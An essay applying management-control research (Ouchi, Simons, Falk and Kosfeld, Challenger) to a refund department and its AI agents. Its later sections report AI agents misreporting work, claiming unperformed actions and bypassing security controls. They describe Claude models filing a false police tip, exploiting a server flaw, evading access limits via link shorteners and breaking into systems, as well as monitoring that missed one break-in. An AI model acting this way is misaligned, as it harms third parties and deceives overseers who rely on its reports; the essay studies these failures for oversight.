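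Explaining the purpose still fails in a case that the list of steps would have caught. Someone copies forty photographs of cut cords from the internet and sends them in under forty names, claiming $80 each time. No claim comes near $500, and paying promptly seems to serve the purpose, so the clerks send out $3,200. Under the list of steps they would have paid nothing, because the requirement to have the item in hand also guarded against fraud, though nobody had told them so. When the head replaces steps with a purpose, she has to work out what each step was protecting and write a limit for it. She might let clerks pay without the goods only if the shop's own records show that the customer bought the heater.

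The head can use both versions, with the steps covering ordinary returns and the purpose and limits covering claims that the steps don't fit. Shattuck recommended turning his experiment into a training exercise, in which a commander and his subordinates respond separately to the same surprise and then compare their reasoning. The head could do this with an invented recall, giving the same claims to her clerks and her AI agent. If the agent rejects all of them as "item not received", she can rewrite the instruction before a real customer has thrown away a recalled heater.

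## Which kinds of control work, and when does tighter control backfire?

Even when a leader words an order well, she still has to make sure people follow it. She can watch how they work (*behaviour control*), measure what they produce (*outcome control*), or choose people who share her aims, train them in the organisation's values and mostly leave them alone (*clan control*). The management scholar Ouchi (1979) argued in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that the choice depends on how well a manager understands the work and how well she can measure its results.

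| | Results are measurable | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager knows how to do the work** | Apollo moon programme: behaviour or outcome control | Tin can factory: behaviour control |
| **Nobody can say exactly how to do it** | Women's fashion boutique: outcome control | Research laboratory: clan control |

In the can factory, a supervisor who knows the process only has to watch the workers and machines, because good cans will come out if every step is right. Cans are also easy to inspect, so the factory is an odd example of results that are hard to measure, but Ouchi's point is that nobody needs to inspect them. The boutique's owner can't write rules for picking dresses that will sell, but she can see how quickly each buyer's stock sells and how far the shop has to mark down the leftovers.

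NASA could specify every step of a moon landing and could see whether the astronauts came back. Checking only the result would have been cheaper, but NASA could not risk a single failure, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step. In a company's research laboratory, no set of rules leads reliably to a discovery, and the company may need decades to find out what a discovery is worth. It therefore hires scientists who have learned over many years what good research looks like, and seminars, conferences and journals reinforce those standards.

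The head of the refund department knows how to match a receipt to a sale, so she can tell clerks how to do it and check that they do. She can also measure how quickly they pay refunds. But when a customer asks for an exception because her husband died before he could return a coat, the head has no rule to give the clerk and no way to measure whether the clerk decided well. For those claims, she needs clerks whose judgement she trusts.

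Clan control is slow to build. Ouchi cites doctors and nurses, whose long training teaches them values as well as skills, and warns that the method works poorly when turnover is high or staff have little in common. A department that replaces half its clerks every year will depend mostly on rules. Rules can't cover every case, so the manager writes them for the common ones and decides the rest herself.

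Competition can sometimes reduce the need for supervision. Ouchi worked with a company whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with only 22 employees, while the company's warehouse had about 1,400. The buyers compared prices from three or four manufacturers, so they didn't have to investigate how efficiently each one worked. Their manager could check their decisions mainly by cost, without following each step of their work. The warehouse had no market price for picking a box off a shelf, so its foremen had to watch people instead.

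### Making a mistake impossible, and questioning the plan

Kenneth Merchant, who wrote about management control in the 1980s, used nearly the same three categories. He added that people may fail to do what a manager wants because they don't know what it is, don't want to do it, or can't. A bonus helps only with unwillingness. He also pointed out that a manager can sometimes avoid the problem, for example by automating a task or keeping a decision for herself.

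He also counted physical and technical limits as a form of control over actions. The head can tell clerks not to pay more than $500 without approval, or she can have the payment system reject any payment over $500 that lacks a code from finance. The system's limit stops even a clerk who doesn't know the rule.

Robert Simons's 1995 book *Levers of Control* describes four control systems: beliefs, boundaries, diagnostic controls and interactive controls. Beliefs and boundaries resemble the purpose and limits in the head's rewritten order. A manager using a diagnostic control compares results with a target and steps in only when they differ. A manager using an interactive control regularly discusses the figures with her subordinates to find out whether the plan still makes sense. If the head asks her team leaders every Monday which claims surprised them, she may hear about a product recall before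 customers start complaining. Ouchi's scheme has no category for interactive controls because it takes the objective as given.

Researchers have tested Simons's framework mostly with surveys. *Taking Stock of Research on the Levers of Control with Meta-Analytic Methods* (2023) found that the results depended partly on how researchers defined diagnostic control, so studies that use the term may describe different practices.

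The psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum found that subordinates can gain control without their managers losing any, though managers often assume otherwise. In research he collected in a 1968 book, members of organisations rated how much influence people at each level had over what happened there. In some organisations, superiors and subordinates both had more influence than their counterparts elsewhere, and these organisations were often more effective. This could happen at the retailer if the clerks persuade the head to accept photographs of recalled heaters. They would have influenced her policy, and she would have more influence over how they handle recalls, because they would be following a rule that works.

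Tannenbaum measured people's impressions, and members of a successful organisation may rate everyone's influence generously. Influence also differs from fidelity to the head's intentions. After the clerks have talked to the head, the department may carry out her intentions more fully partly because she now intends what the clerks already wanted to do.

### Targets travel further than supervision

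A 1978 study by Ouchi used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to examine how control passes down a hierarchy. Managers whose superiors judged them by results (outcome control) mostly judged their own subordinates the same way, and this pattern held through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next.

A department head can divide a target of 10,000 refunds a month among ten team leaders, and each can divide her 1,000 among ten clerks. But how closely a team leader watches her clerks depends on local conditions, such as whether she has done the job herself. A head who supervises her team leaders closely therefore can't assume that they supervise their clerks closely too.

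The study tracked the kind of control, not the content of orders, so it doesn't give a value for Williamson's α. But it suggests a danger that a measurable deadline could reach the clerks through every layer while the care that should go with it depends on each team leader. Earlier research across five levels of a hierarchy found that managers used output measures when they needed to prove their own performance to others. A team leader may collect figures because her superior wants them, even if she learns little about the work from them.

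### What 120 samples show about control and performance

*Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) combined 108 studies, which contained 120 independent samples and nearly 24,000 observations. The studies covered whole firms, business units, project teams and individual employees. The table gives the correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. The last column estimates how much the true correlation varies across settings.

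| Kind of control | Samples | Observations | Correlation with performance (95% confidence interval) | Range covering 95% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 91 | 19,038 | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.29) | −0.22 to 0.61 |
| Behaviour | 97 | 19,703 | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | −0.12 to 0.58 |
| Clan | 58 | 10,060 | 0.32 (0.26 to 0.38) | −0.14 to 0.68 |

On average, organisations with more control of any kind perform somewhat better. Behaviour control has a correlation of 0.26 with performance, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The relationship also varies a lot between settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, more outcome control goes with worse performance in roughly 15% of settings, and more behaviour or clan control does in 8% or 9%.

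Part of that variation fits Ouchi's scheme. Behaviour control correlated at about 0.3 with performance in sales and in developing information systems, but at only 0.11 in developing new products, where managers are less likely to know the right steps in advance. The figure for new products is imprecise because it comes from only eight samples. Clan control fits the scheme less well, because Ouchi recommended it for work that managers can neither prescribe nor measure, yet it correlated with better performance in every type of task, including sales.

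These findings don't show that the head should replace her checks with team lunches. One question used to measure clan control was whether the team had a strong community feeling, which success may create. In studies that followed organisations over time, the correlation between clan control and performance was still 0.30, which makes it less likely that success explains the link but doesn't rule it out. Most studies also relied on people's own ratings of performance. For outcome control, the correlation was 0.25 in the 82 samples with such ratings and 0.14 in the seven with company records. The gap could be due to chance, but seven samples are too few to exclude a real difference.

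Sihag and Rijsdijk also conclude that the three kinds of control are complements, meaning that each makes the others more effective. Their evidence doesn't establish this. They first estimate a direct effect for each kind of control, with the others held constant. These effects are about 0.10 for outcome control, 0.10 for behaviour control and 0.22 for clan control. Organisations that use one kind tend to use the others too, with correlations of 0.53 between outcome and behaviour control and 0.37 between outcome and clan control. The total effect of outcome control is then

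0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22) = 0.234.

They count outcome control as a complement to the others because its total effect (0.234) is greater than its direct effect (0.10). But the total will exceed the direct effect whenever the controls tend to occur together and each is associated with better performance. For example, shops with good locks tend to have alarms as well, and both prevent burglaries. The same calculation would therefore classify locks and alarms as complements even if an alarm added little to a shop that already had a good lock. A proper test would compare organisations that use both controls with those that use one or neither, but very few of the studies reported the figures needed for that.

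One result is a reason not to rely on targets alone. With the other two kinds of control held constant, outcome control had a negative effect (−0.15) on how well people coordinated and shared information. Only six samples measured this, but the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts it. A clerk whose bonus depends on her own refund count has little reason to stop and help a colleague.

### The hidden costs of control

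The head can't predict from correlations what will happen if she controls her current clerks more tightly. Ouchi thought explicit, obvious monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what the rules require and then need even closer supervision.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this idea with a game. Each delegate received 120 points and decided how many to give up for a principal, who got two points for every one given. The principal could leave the delegate free to choose or impose a minimum. Delegates stated in advance what they would give in each case. A selfish delegate would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

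| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

When the principal imposed a minimum of 5, she received about half of what she would have received otherwise. Most delegates gave less when she controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. In another version, the rules of the game set a minimum of 10 for everybody. Delegates then gave considerably more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum, so they were objecting to her decision and not to the limit.

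A higher minimum did less harm because it got more out of the selfish delegates. Suppose seven of the head's ten clerks each check 20 doubtful receipts a day without being told to, and the other three check none, so the total is 140. The head then requires at least five checks a day. The three lazy clerks now do 15 between them, but the other seven feel insulted and drop to 17 each, so the total falls to 134. If she had required ten and the seven had reacted the same way, the total would have been 149. A weak rule can therefore be the worst choice, because it offends the conscientious clerks and requires almost nothing of the rest.

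*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 people. Some delegates again gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The effect is real but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested.

The same researchers ran another version in which 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose in the game, and the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. Questionnaires about imaginary workplaces also produced answers much like those in the original study. People seem to object to control more strongly when they lose nothing by objecting. If the head asks her clerks whether a new check would make them work less, their answers will probably exaggerate the damage.

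How people react also depends on their relationship with the person controlling them. In a later version of the game, control no longer reduced effort when both sides had informally agreed on what to do and the minimum applied to the principal as well as the delegate. In *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control*, Riener and Wiederhold (2016) had some pairs first play a coordination game. These delegates worked harder than those who had started out alone, but control reduced their effort by more. A head who has spent years building trust has more to lose from a clumsy new rule than one who has just arrived.

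### Buying paper in Pakistan and building roads in Nigeria

Laboratory games leave out the important fact that the person doing the checking is usually a delegate too. In an experiment published in 2021, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officials in 26 districts who bought ordinary supplies such as paper for public offices. Auditors had to approve the paperwork before the government paid a supplier.

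The researchers divided the officials at random into four groups. One group got more freedom, including cash for small purchases and a shorter list of documents that auditors could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both, and the rest carried on as before.

Giving officials more freedom, without bonuses, reduced prices by 9% for goods of the same quality. Prices fell more where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the auditor didn't cause delays. A bonus does little to help an official find bargains if suppliers know they may wait months to be paid.

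The auditors were there to stop officials from wasting public money, but the approval step gave them power over every purchase and no reason to act quickly. The head's rule that finance must approve refunds above $500 carries the same risk. If finance approves them within an hour, the rule does little harm. If finance leaves them until the end of the month, a bonus for fast clerks won't help, and she would do better to raise the limit or give finance a deadline.

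Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found a similar pattern in Nigeria. In a 2018 study, they compared independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects with a survey of management in the organisations responsible. More than a third of the projects had never started. Completion rates were 18% higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy for their officials, and 14% lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring.

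This study was observational, so the monitoring may not have caused the failures. Ministers might watch an agency more closely because it often fails to finish its work. But the result agrees with the one from Pakistan, where researchers assigned freedom at random.

A later study by Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams of more than 3,600 tasks in Ghana's civil service helps explain when monitoring hurts. Officials again completed more tasks where they had more autonomy, and fewer where there were more incentives and monitoring. The negative link with monitoring was weaker for tasks that officials could define clearly in advance. This is close to what Ouchi's scheme predicts, because a superior can check work sensibly only if she knows what it should look like.

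### When to tighten and when to let go

The findings of these studies conflict less than they seem to. Control helps when the delegate's carelessness or self-interest causes most of the loss, and it hurts when the controller causes more loss than she prevents. Punjab's government had designed its controls for dishonest buyers, but slow auditors cost it more in many offices. Before tightening a rule, the head should find out where claims go wrong. A second check could save money if clerks are paying forged claims, but it will probably make things worse if most complaints are about waiting.

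The controller also has to know enough to judge the work. A team leader can tell whether a clerk has matched a receipt, but she can't easily tell from a form whether the clerk was right to make an exception. If she has to approve exceptions anyway, she may just refuse them, since nobody will blame her for following the rules.

Finally, people have to accept the control. In laboratory experiments, participants accepted a minimum more readily when it applied to everyone or when they had agreed to it. The head could therefore apply a check to the whole department, rather than only to the clerks she distrusts, and explain that it is meant to catch forged receipts. But an explanation won't make a pointless check useful, and clerks can usually tell when a check is pointless.

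### The same scheme for AI agents

Permissions and required approvals are the closest thing to behaviour control for an AI agent. They tend to be stricter than the equivalent controls on people, because software can make a forbidden action impossible, as in Merchant's technical limits. A fixed workflow also controls behaviour. Xian and colleagues describe two ways to build medical systems from AI agents. In one, each agent handles a step in a standard procedure. The work follows a predictable path, so it is easier to find errors and enforce rules. In the other, agents with different medical specialities give their opinions on a case, and the system can choose which of them to consult. By Ouchi's reasoning, the fixed procedure suits illnesses for which doctors already know the right steps.

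Outcome control means testing what the agent produces. It works best when software can easily check the results, which is one reason companies trust agents with code before they trust them with judgement. But an agent may pass the test without doing the job, as when a support agent marks a ticket as resolved without solving the customer's problem.

In their February 2026 proposal for "intelligent delegation", Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching oversight to features of the task, including its *verifiability* (how easily somebody can check the result) and *reversibility* (how far anyone can undo it). A principal can delegate a mathematical proof to an agent she doesn't trust, because a program can check it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or intensive supervision. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. The table applies these two features to the refund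 department.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Sorting claims by product: check the totals afterwards | Paying a refund: have software check the amount and approval before the money leaves |
| **Hard to check** | Drafting a reply to an upset customer: have a person read it before it goes out | Telling the police that a customer has committed fraud: leave the decision to a person |

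Ouchi's moon programme belongs in the top right-hand corner. NASA could easily see whether a landing had succeeded, but by then it was too late to correct a failure. Ouchi's scheme covers this case only through his remark about the cost of failure, so adding reversibility is useful.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that monitoring could be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Fixed checks are enough in a stable environment, but in an uncertain one they would have the agent bring in a person when something unusual comes up. They want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to notice that a permitted request is ambiguous in its context and to question it or ask a person to confirm it. They warn that without this ability, a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain of agents that each do as they are told. They add that thorough monitoring of high-stakes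 work may cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper.

It is hard to get an agent to stop and ask at the right moments. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so an agent's own confidence is an unreliable guide to when it should ask. But if the agent asks about everything and sends the head 200 questions a day, she will either delay the work, like the slow auditor from Punjab, or start approving requests unread. She could instead require it to ask about certain claims, such as any above $500 or without returned goods, and let it decide when else to ask.

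Tighter control can backfire with AI agents even though nobody takes offence. In the office tests described earlier, supervisor agents that narrowed their workers' permissions blocked many actions the work required. This resembles the Punjab result more than the laboratory one.

### Can training make an AI agent share an organisation's values?

Training in values is the nearest thing AI agents have to clan control. A developer tries to give a model good aims and judgement so that it will act well in situations that no rule or test covers. The refund department would rely on that training when an agent handles the case of the widow's coat. Its success depends largely on whether it affects the model's behaviour in situations unlike those the model was trained on.

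In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

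Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who trains a model this way may therefore mistake a high score for good values. The head could make the same mistake. If she gives the agent's supplier her twenty hardest claims and the supplier trains the model on them, the agent will probably get those twenty right, but she will have learned very little about how it handles other claims.

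In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carried over well in their tests. But it suggests that such success is not yet normal, and a customer can't tell from a developer's description of a model's character in which situations the model will behave that way.

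Clan control has safeguards with people that it lacks with AI agents. A company can watch a scientist's career for years before hiring her, and her colleagues will argue with her if her standards slip. Even so, Ouchi warned that a clan can drift far off course before anybody corrects it, because its members judge one another slowly and indirectly. Turnover matters less with AI models than with people, because each copy arrives already trained. But any gap in that training will be in every copy a department uses, whereas a hundred clerks are unlikely to share one clerk's odd idea about which customers deserve sympathy.

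Developers can also train models to accept other forms of control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail if it can finish only by getting around the rules.

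Suppose finance's approval system breaks down when an $800 refund is due. An agent that puts the deadline first might split the refund into two payments of $400. One that follows Microsoft's draft would leave it unpaid and tell the head why. The customer would wait longer, but the head would still decide whether to make an exception. The draft describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave but doesn't show that they do. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

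### Does an AI agent mind being watched?

The delegates in Kosfeld and Falk's game gave less because they felt distrusted. Employees who resent a new check may also stop volunteering information, do the minimum or leave. AI agents aren't known to react in these ways, and an agent has no goodwill towards the head that a $500 limit could reduce.

Language models learn from human writing, including plenty about resentful employees. A model could conceivably do worse work after an insulting instruction because people in its training text do. The head can easily test for this by giving an agent the same hundred claims twice, once with a neutral instruction to record each receipt number and once with a note that she doesn't trust it and will check everything. If the results are equally good, she can choose her checks by what they catch and how much work they take.

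The head would still have to consider how controls on the agent affect the people around it. If every payment the agent makes needs a clerk's signature, the clerk may feel that the head has turned her into a rubber stamp, and may start signing without reading. Controlling the agent more tightly would then make the person checking it less careful.

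## How can a leader find out what was actually done?

A clerk who signs without reading also gives the head false information, because the head will assume that somebody checked the payment. The head sees very few refunds herself. She learns about the rest from signatures, dashboards and her team leaders, and bases her next orders on what she learns.

### Why bad news arrives softened

People dislike delivering bad news, even to strangers. In experiments published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to tell another participant to phone home. Students who believed the news from home was good usually mentioned it, while those who believed it was bad were more likely to mention only the phone call. In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that people took longer to tell someone he had failed a test than to tell him he had passed, but only if he could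 see them. The people giving the results seem to have worried more about how they would look than about his feelings.

A subordinate may also hide problems to protect their career. In 1962, William Read studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and a subordinate, in three companies and measured how well they agreed about which of the subordinate's problems were hardest. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the less the pair agreed (a correlation of −0.41), though the link was weaker if the subordinate trusted the superior. Poor agreement could also mean the superior wasn't listening.

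Later studies asked people directly. In a 2003 study by Frances Milliken and colleagues, 85% of the 40 employees interviewed said they had at least once kept an important concern from their boss. In a 2007 survey by Andrew Snow and colleagues, 56 software project managers said they biased about 60% of their status reports. They were more than twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. Both samples are small, and people may not admit to everything.

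Small optimistic errors in reports can add up to a large one, because they all flatter the person reporting and so don't cancel out. Suppose each of the ten team leaders has 30 overdue refunds but reports 20, because she expects to clear the other ten by Friday. The head hears about 200 overdue refunds when there are 300. If the team leaders had simply miscounted, some would have reported too many and others too few, and the total would have been about right.

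### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission, led by William Rogers, that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

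Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers whose figure was more than 300 times lower. Rank alone doesn't explain the optimism, though. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines very well and were still far more confident than NASA's engineers, perhaps because their company was selling the engines.

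The Shuttle's later record supports the engineers. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles before retiring the Shuttle in 2011. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been roughly one in a million.

The 24 successful flights that NASA's managers could point to before the accident were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all 24 would succeed 79% of the time. The near failures were more informative. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through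 under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated their figure to keep government money coming, or may have believed it, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. The commission found a clear example of poor communication. The night before the launch, the company that made the boosters first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), then withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The people who made the final decision to launch never heard of the original advice.

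In a later memoir, Feynman described a simple way to reveal such a gap. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't put a number on it and, when Feynman pressed him, gave 1 in 100,000. The head could ask a clerk, a team leader and someone in finance to write down how many of last month's refunds were late. If their answers differ widely, she can start by investigating late refunds.

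### Can a leader lose the ability to find out?

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organisation eventually reaches *uncontrollability*, the point where its leader can't even diagnose what is wrong. This can happen even when subordinates are honest and hard-working, because a leader who knows less asks worse questions. If the head doesn't know that customers are throwing away recalled heaters, she won't ask how many of those customers are waiting for a refund. She will then learn nothing from the answers she gets, so her next questions will be no better.

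Their computer model follows one superior and one subordinate. Let I be the share of the necessary information that the superior has. Leaving out random errors, her share after one round of questions and answers is

I^1.2 + r,

where r is information that she gets without asking the right question, such as routine accounts or something the subordinate volunteers. In the program that the paper prints, r is 0.003. A superior who starts with 99% then rises to 99.1%, but one who starts with 98% falls to 97.9%. Anyone below about 98.5% keeps falling, faster and faster at first. Random errors in the messages sooner or later push her below that level. In eight of ten simulations, control collapsed within 100 decision periods, at an unpredictable moment. The other two collapsed when the simulation ran for longer.

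The collapse depends on the exponent of 1.2. In an earlier version with an exponent of 1, control went up and down but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn considered this unrealistic and changed it, citing experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. Those experiments make an exponent above 1 plausible, but nobody has measured the exponent in an organisation.

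They accept that cross-checks and works councils, which give managers a second source of information, can postpone the collapse, but say that adding such sources to the model would not change the overall pattern. Their formula suggests that it could. Before r is added, the most a superior can lose in one round is about 6.7 percentage points, when she has 40% of the information. If r is 0.07 instead of 0.003, she therefore gains information from any starting point and recovers completely. With random errors she would need a somewhat larger r, but collapse would then be neither inevitable nor irreversible.

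None of these numbers describes a real company, but they show which sources a leader needs. A customer's complaint about a heater helps the head even if the head has never thought to ask about heaters. She can also learn by spending an afternoon handling claims herself, or from a friend who buys a kettle, returns it and reports what happened. She can lose these sources too, for instance if team leaders start answering the complaints and stop passing them on. Uncontrollability is therefore a real danger, but the model doesn't show that it is inevitable. The claim that it is inevitable "in the long run" sets no deadline, and its authors admit that nobody can directly disprove it.

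Their anecdotes are more persuasive about how a leader can stay ignorant. In the 1980s, one of them came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone that had no transport because the local government hadn't provided any. After two or three years the foreign experts were still there, doing no useful surveying. The budget was probably in perfect order, and someone in the hierarchy had decided not to tell his superior about the lack of progress. They think BP's managers also controlled the company's finances well in the 2000s but knew too little about its safety before the Texas City refinery and Deepwater Horizon disasters. A leader who receives accurate financial reports may assume that everything else is under control too.

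### Why the checker needs her own source

Audits can reveal what reports leave out if the auditor inspects the work itself. In a study published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken examined more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material had been used, which receipts alone could not show. They then estimated what the materials and labour should have cost and compared this with what the villages said they had spent. Some villages were told beforehand that government auditors would certainly visit, while the others faced about a 4% chance of an audit. The certainty of an audit reduced missing money by eight percentage points, though a good deal still disappeared.

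An auditor also needs a reason to report what she finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories and published it in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

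Feynman praised how NASA checked the Shuttle's flight software. After the programmers had tested their work, a separate group took what he called "an adversary attitude" and tested the finished product as a customer would. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times, and NASA treated each as serious and investigated its cause.

The same principle applies to an AI agent's reports. Suppose the refund agent marks a claim as "paid" when no money has left the bank. A dashboard that counts those marks will repeat the error, and so will a second AI agent that reads the first one's summary. The head has to compare the marks with the bank's records, and the amounts with the shop's record of each sale. Similarly, finding the silent errors that AI agents introduce into a document requires comparing it with the original file.

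She can check a random sample of claims instead of every one. If 2% of the "paid" claims are false, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one false claim. But if the agent makes a disastrous payment once in 10,000 claims, she would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance of finding one. For rare, costly errors, she would do better to check every payment above a certain size before it goes out.

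### What users notice about their AI agents

In October 2026, Mittal and colleagues published the most complete study so far of how AI agents fail their users. They collected 163,487 posts written on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds in a scheme they call MANDATE. They then used the language model GPT-5.1 to search every post for those failures. The researchers checked its results against human judgements on 95 posts. About 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures that people found.

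One paper found 6,623 failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%) an agent had reported an action that it never took. One user had an agent update 15 files and later discovered that, in one of them, the agent had written the new code but nothing in the program used it.

Complaints that agents ignored instructions, departed from a plan or failed to follow the expected procedure in some other way fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures over the 18 months. This drop doesn't prove that agents became better at following instructions, though they may have. If such complaints stayed at 31 a month while all others rose from 69 to 119, their share would also fall to 21%. The share of complaints about agents that wasted resources, ran on without progress or stopped too early grew. The researchers suggest that people may now give agents longer tasks because the agents follow instructions better.

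The 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, they gave an agent that bypasses a security control an average severity of 4.2 out of 5. Only 5 of 17 people reported experiencing this, compared with 15 of 17 for an agent that gives in to the user despite contrary evidence. The true number may be higher, because people can report only the failures they have noticed.

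These are people's opinions of how noticeable each failure is, not a test of whether they notice it. Each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings, and people who hadn't experienced a failure tended to think it more severe and harder to notice than those who had. Most of the Reddit posts came from people who use agents for programming.

At the start of the study, participants described a time when an agent had let them down, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology. Yet when they read an example, 13 of 16 said it had happened to them. The head will probably learn more about the refund agent by going through a list of possible failures with her clerks than by asking whether they have had any trouble with it. One participant in the study no longer relies on an agent's summary and always looks at the actual changes.

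### The false tip that took two months to find

The company that develops an AI agent has far more complete records than the agent's users do, but someone still has to search them. On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect.

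According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Police say that Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told them on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective ever saw it. It was in police records all along, but the police had no reason to look for it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

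Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company says that the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

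Search Engine Journal reports that in another of these cases, Haiku submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission, because it expected one more confirmation page. In the server case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a script that would return any file on the server, read the script's own code, found a flaw there and used it to finish its calculation. A principal who saw only the finished calculation would have had no reason to ask how the model got it.

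These cases came out of a review that began with more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the first search missed one of these break-ins. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three. Preparing for an outside check revealed the mistake. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth break-in.

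Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found no other incidents as serious as the first four. But Claude was reviewing Claude's own transcripts, and copies of one model can miss the same problems.

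Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such actions. In a test, the tools stopped every reported case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Stopping known cases is a sensible minimum requirement, but it is little evidence that the tools would stop kinds of action nobody has found yet. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable.

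### When does delegation still pay?

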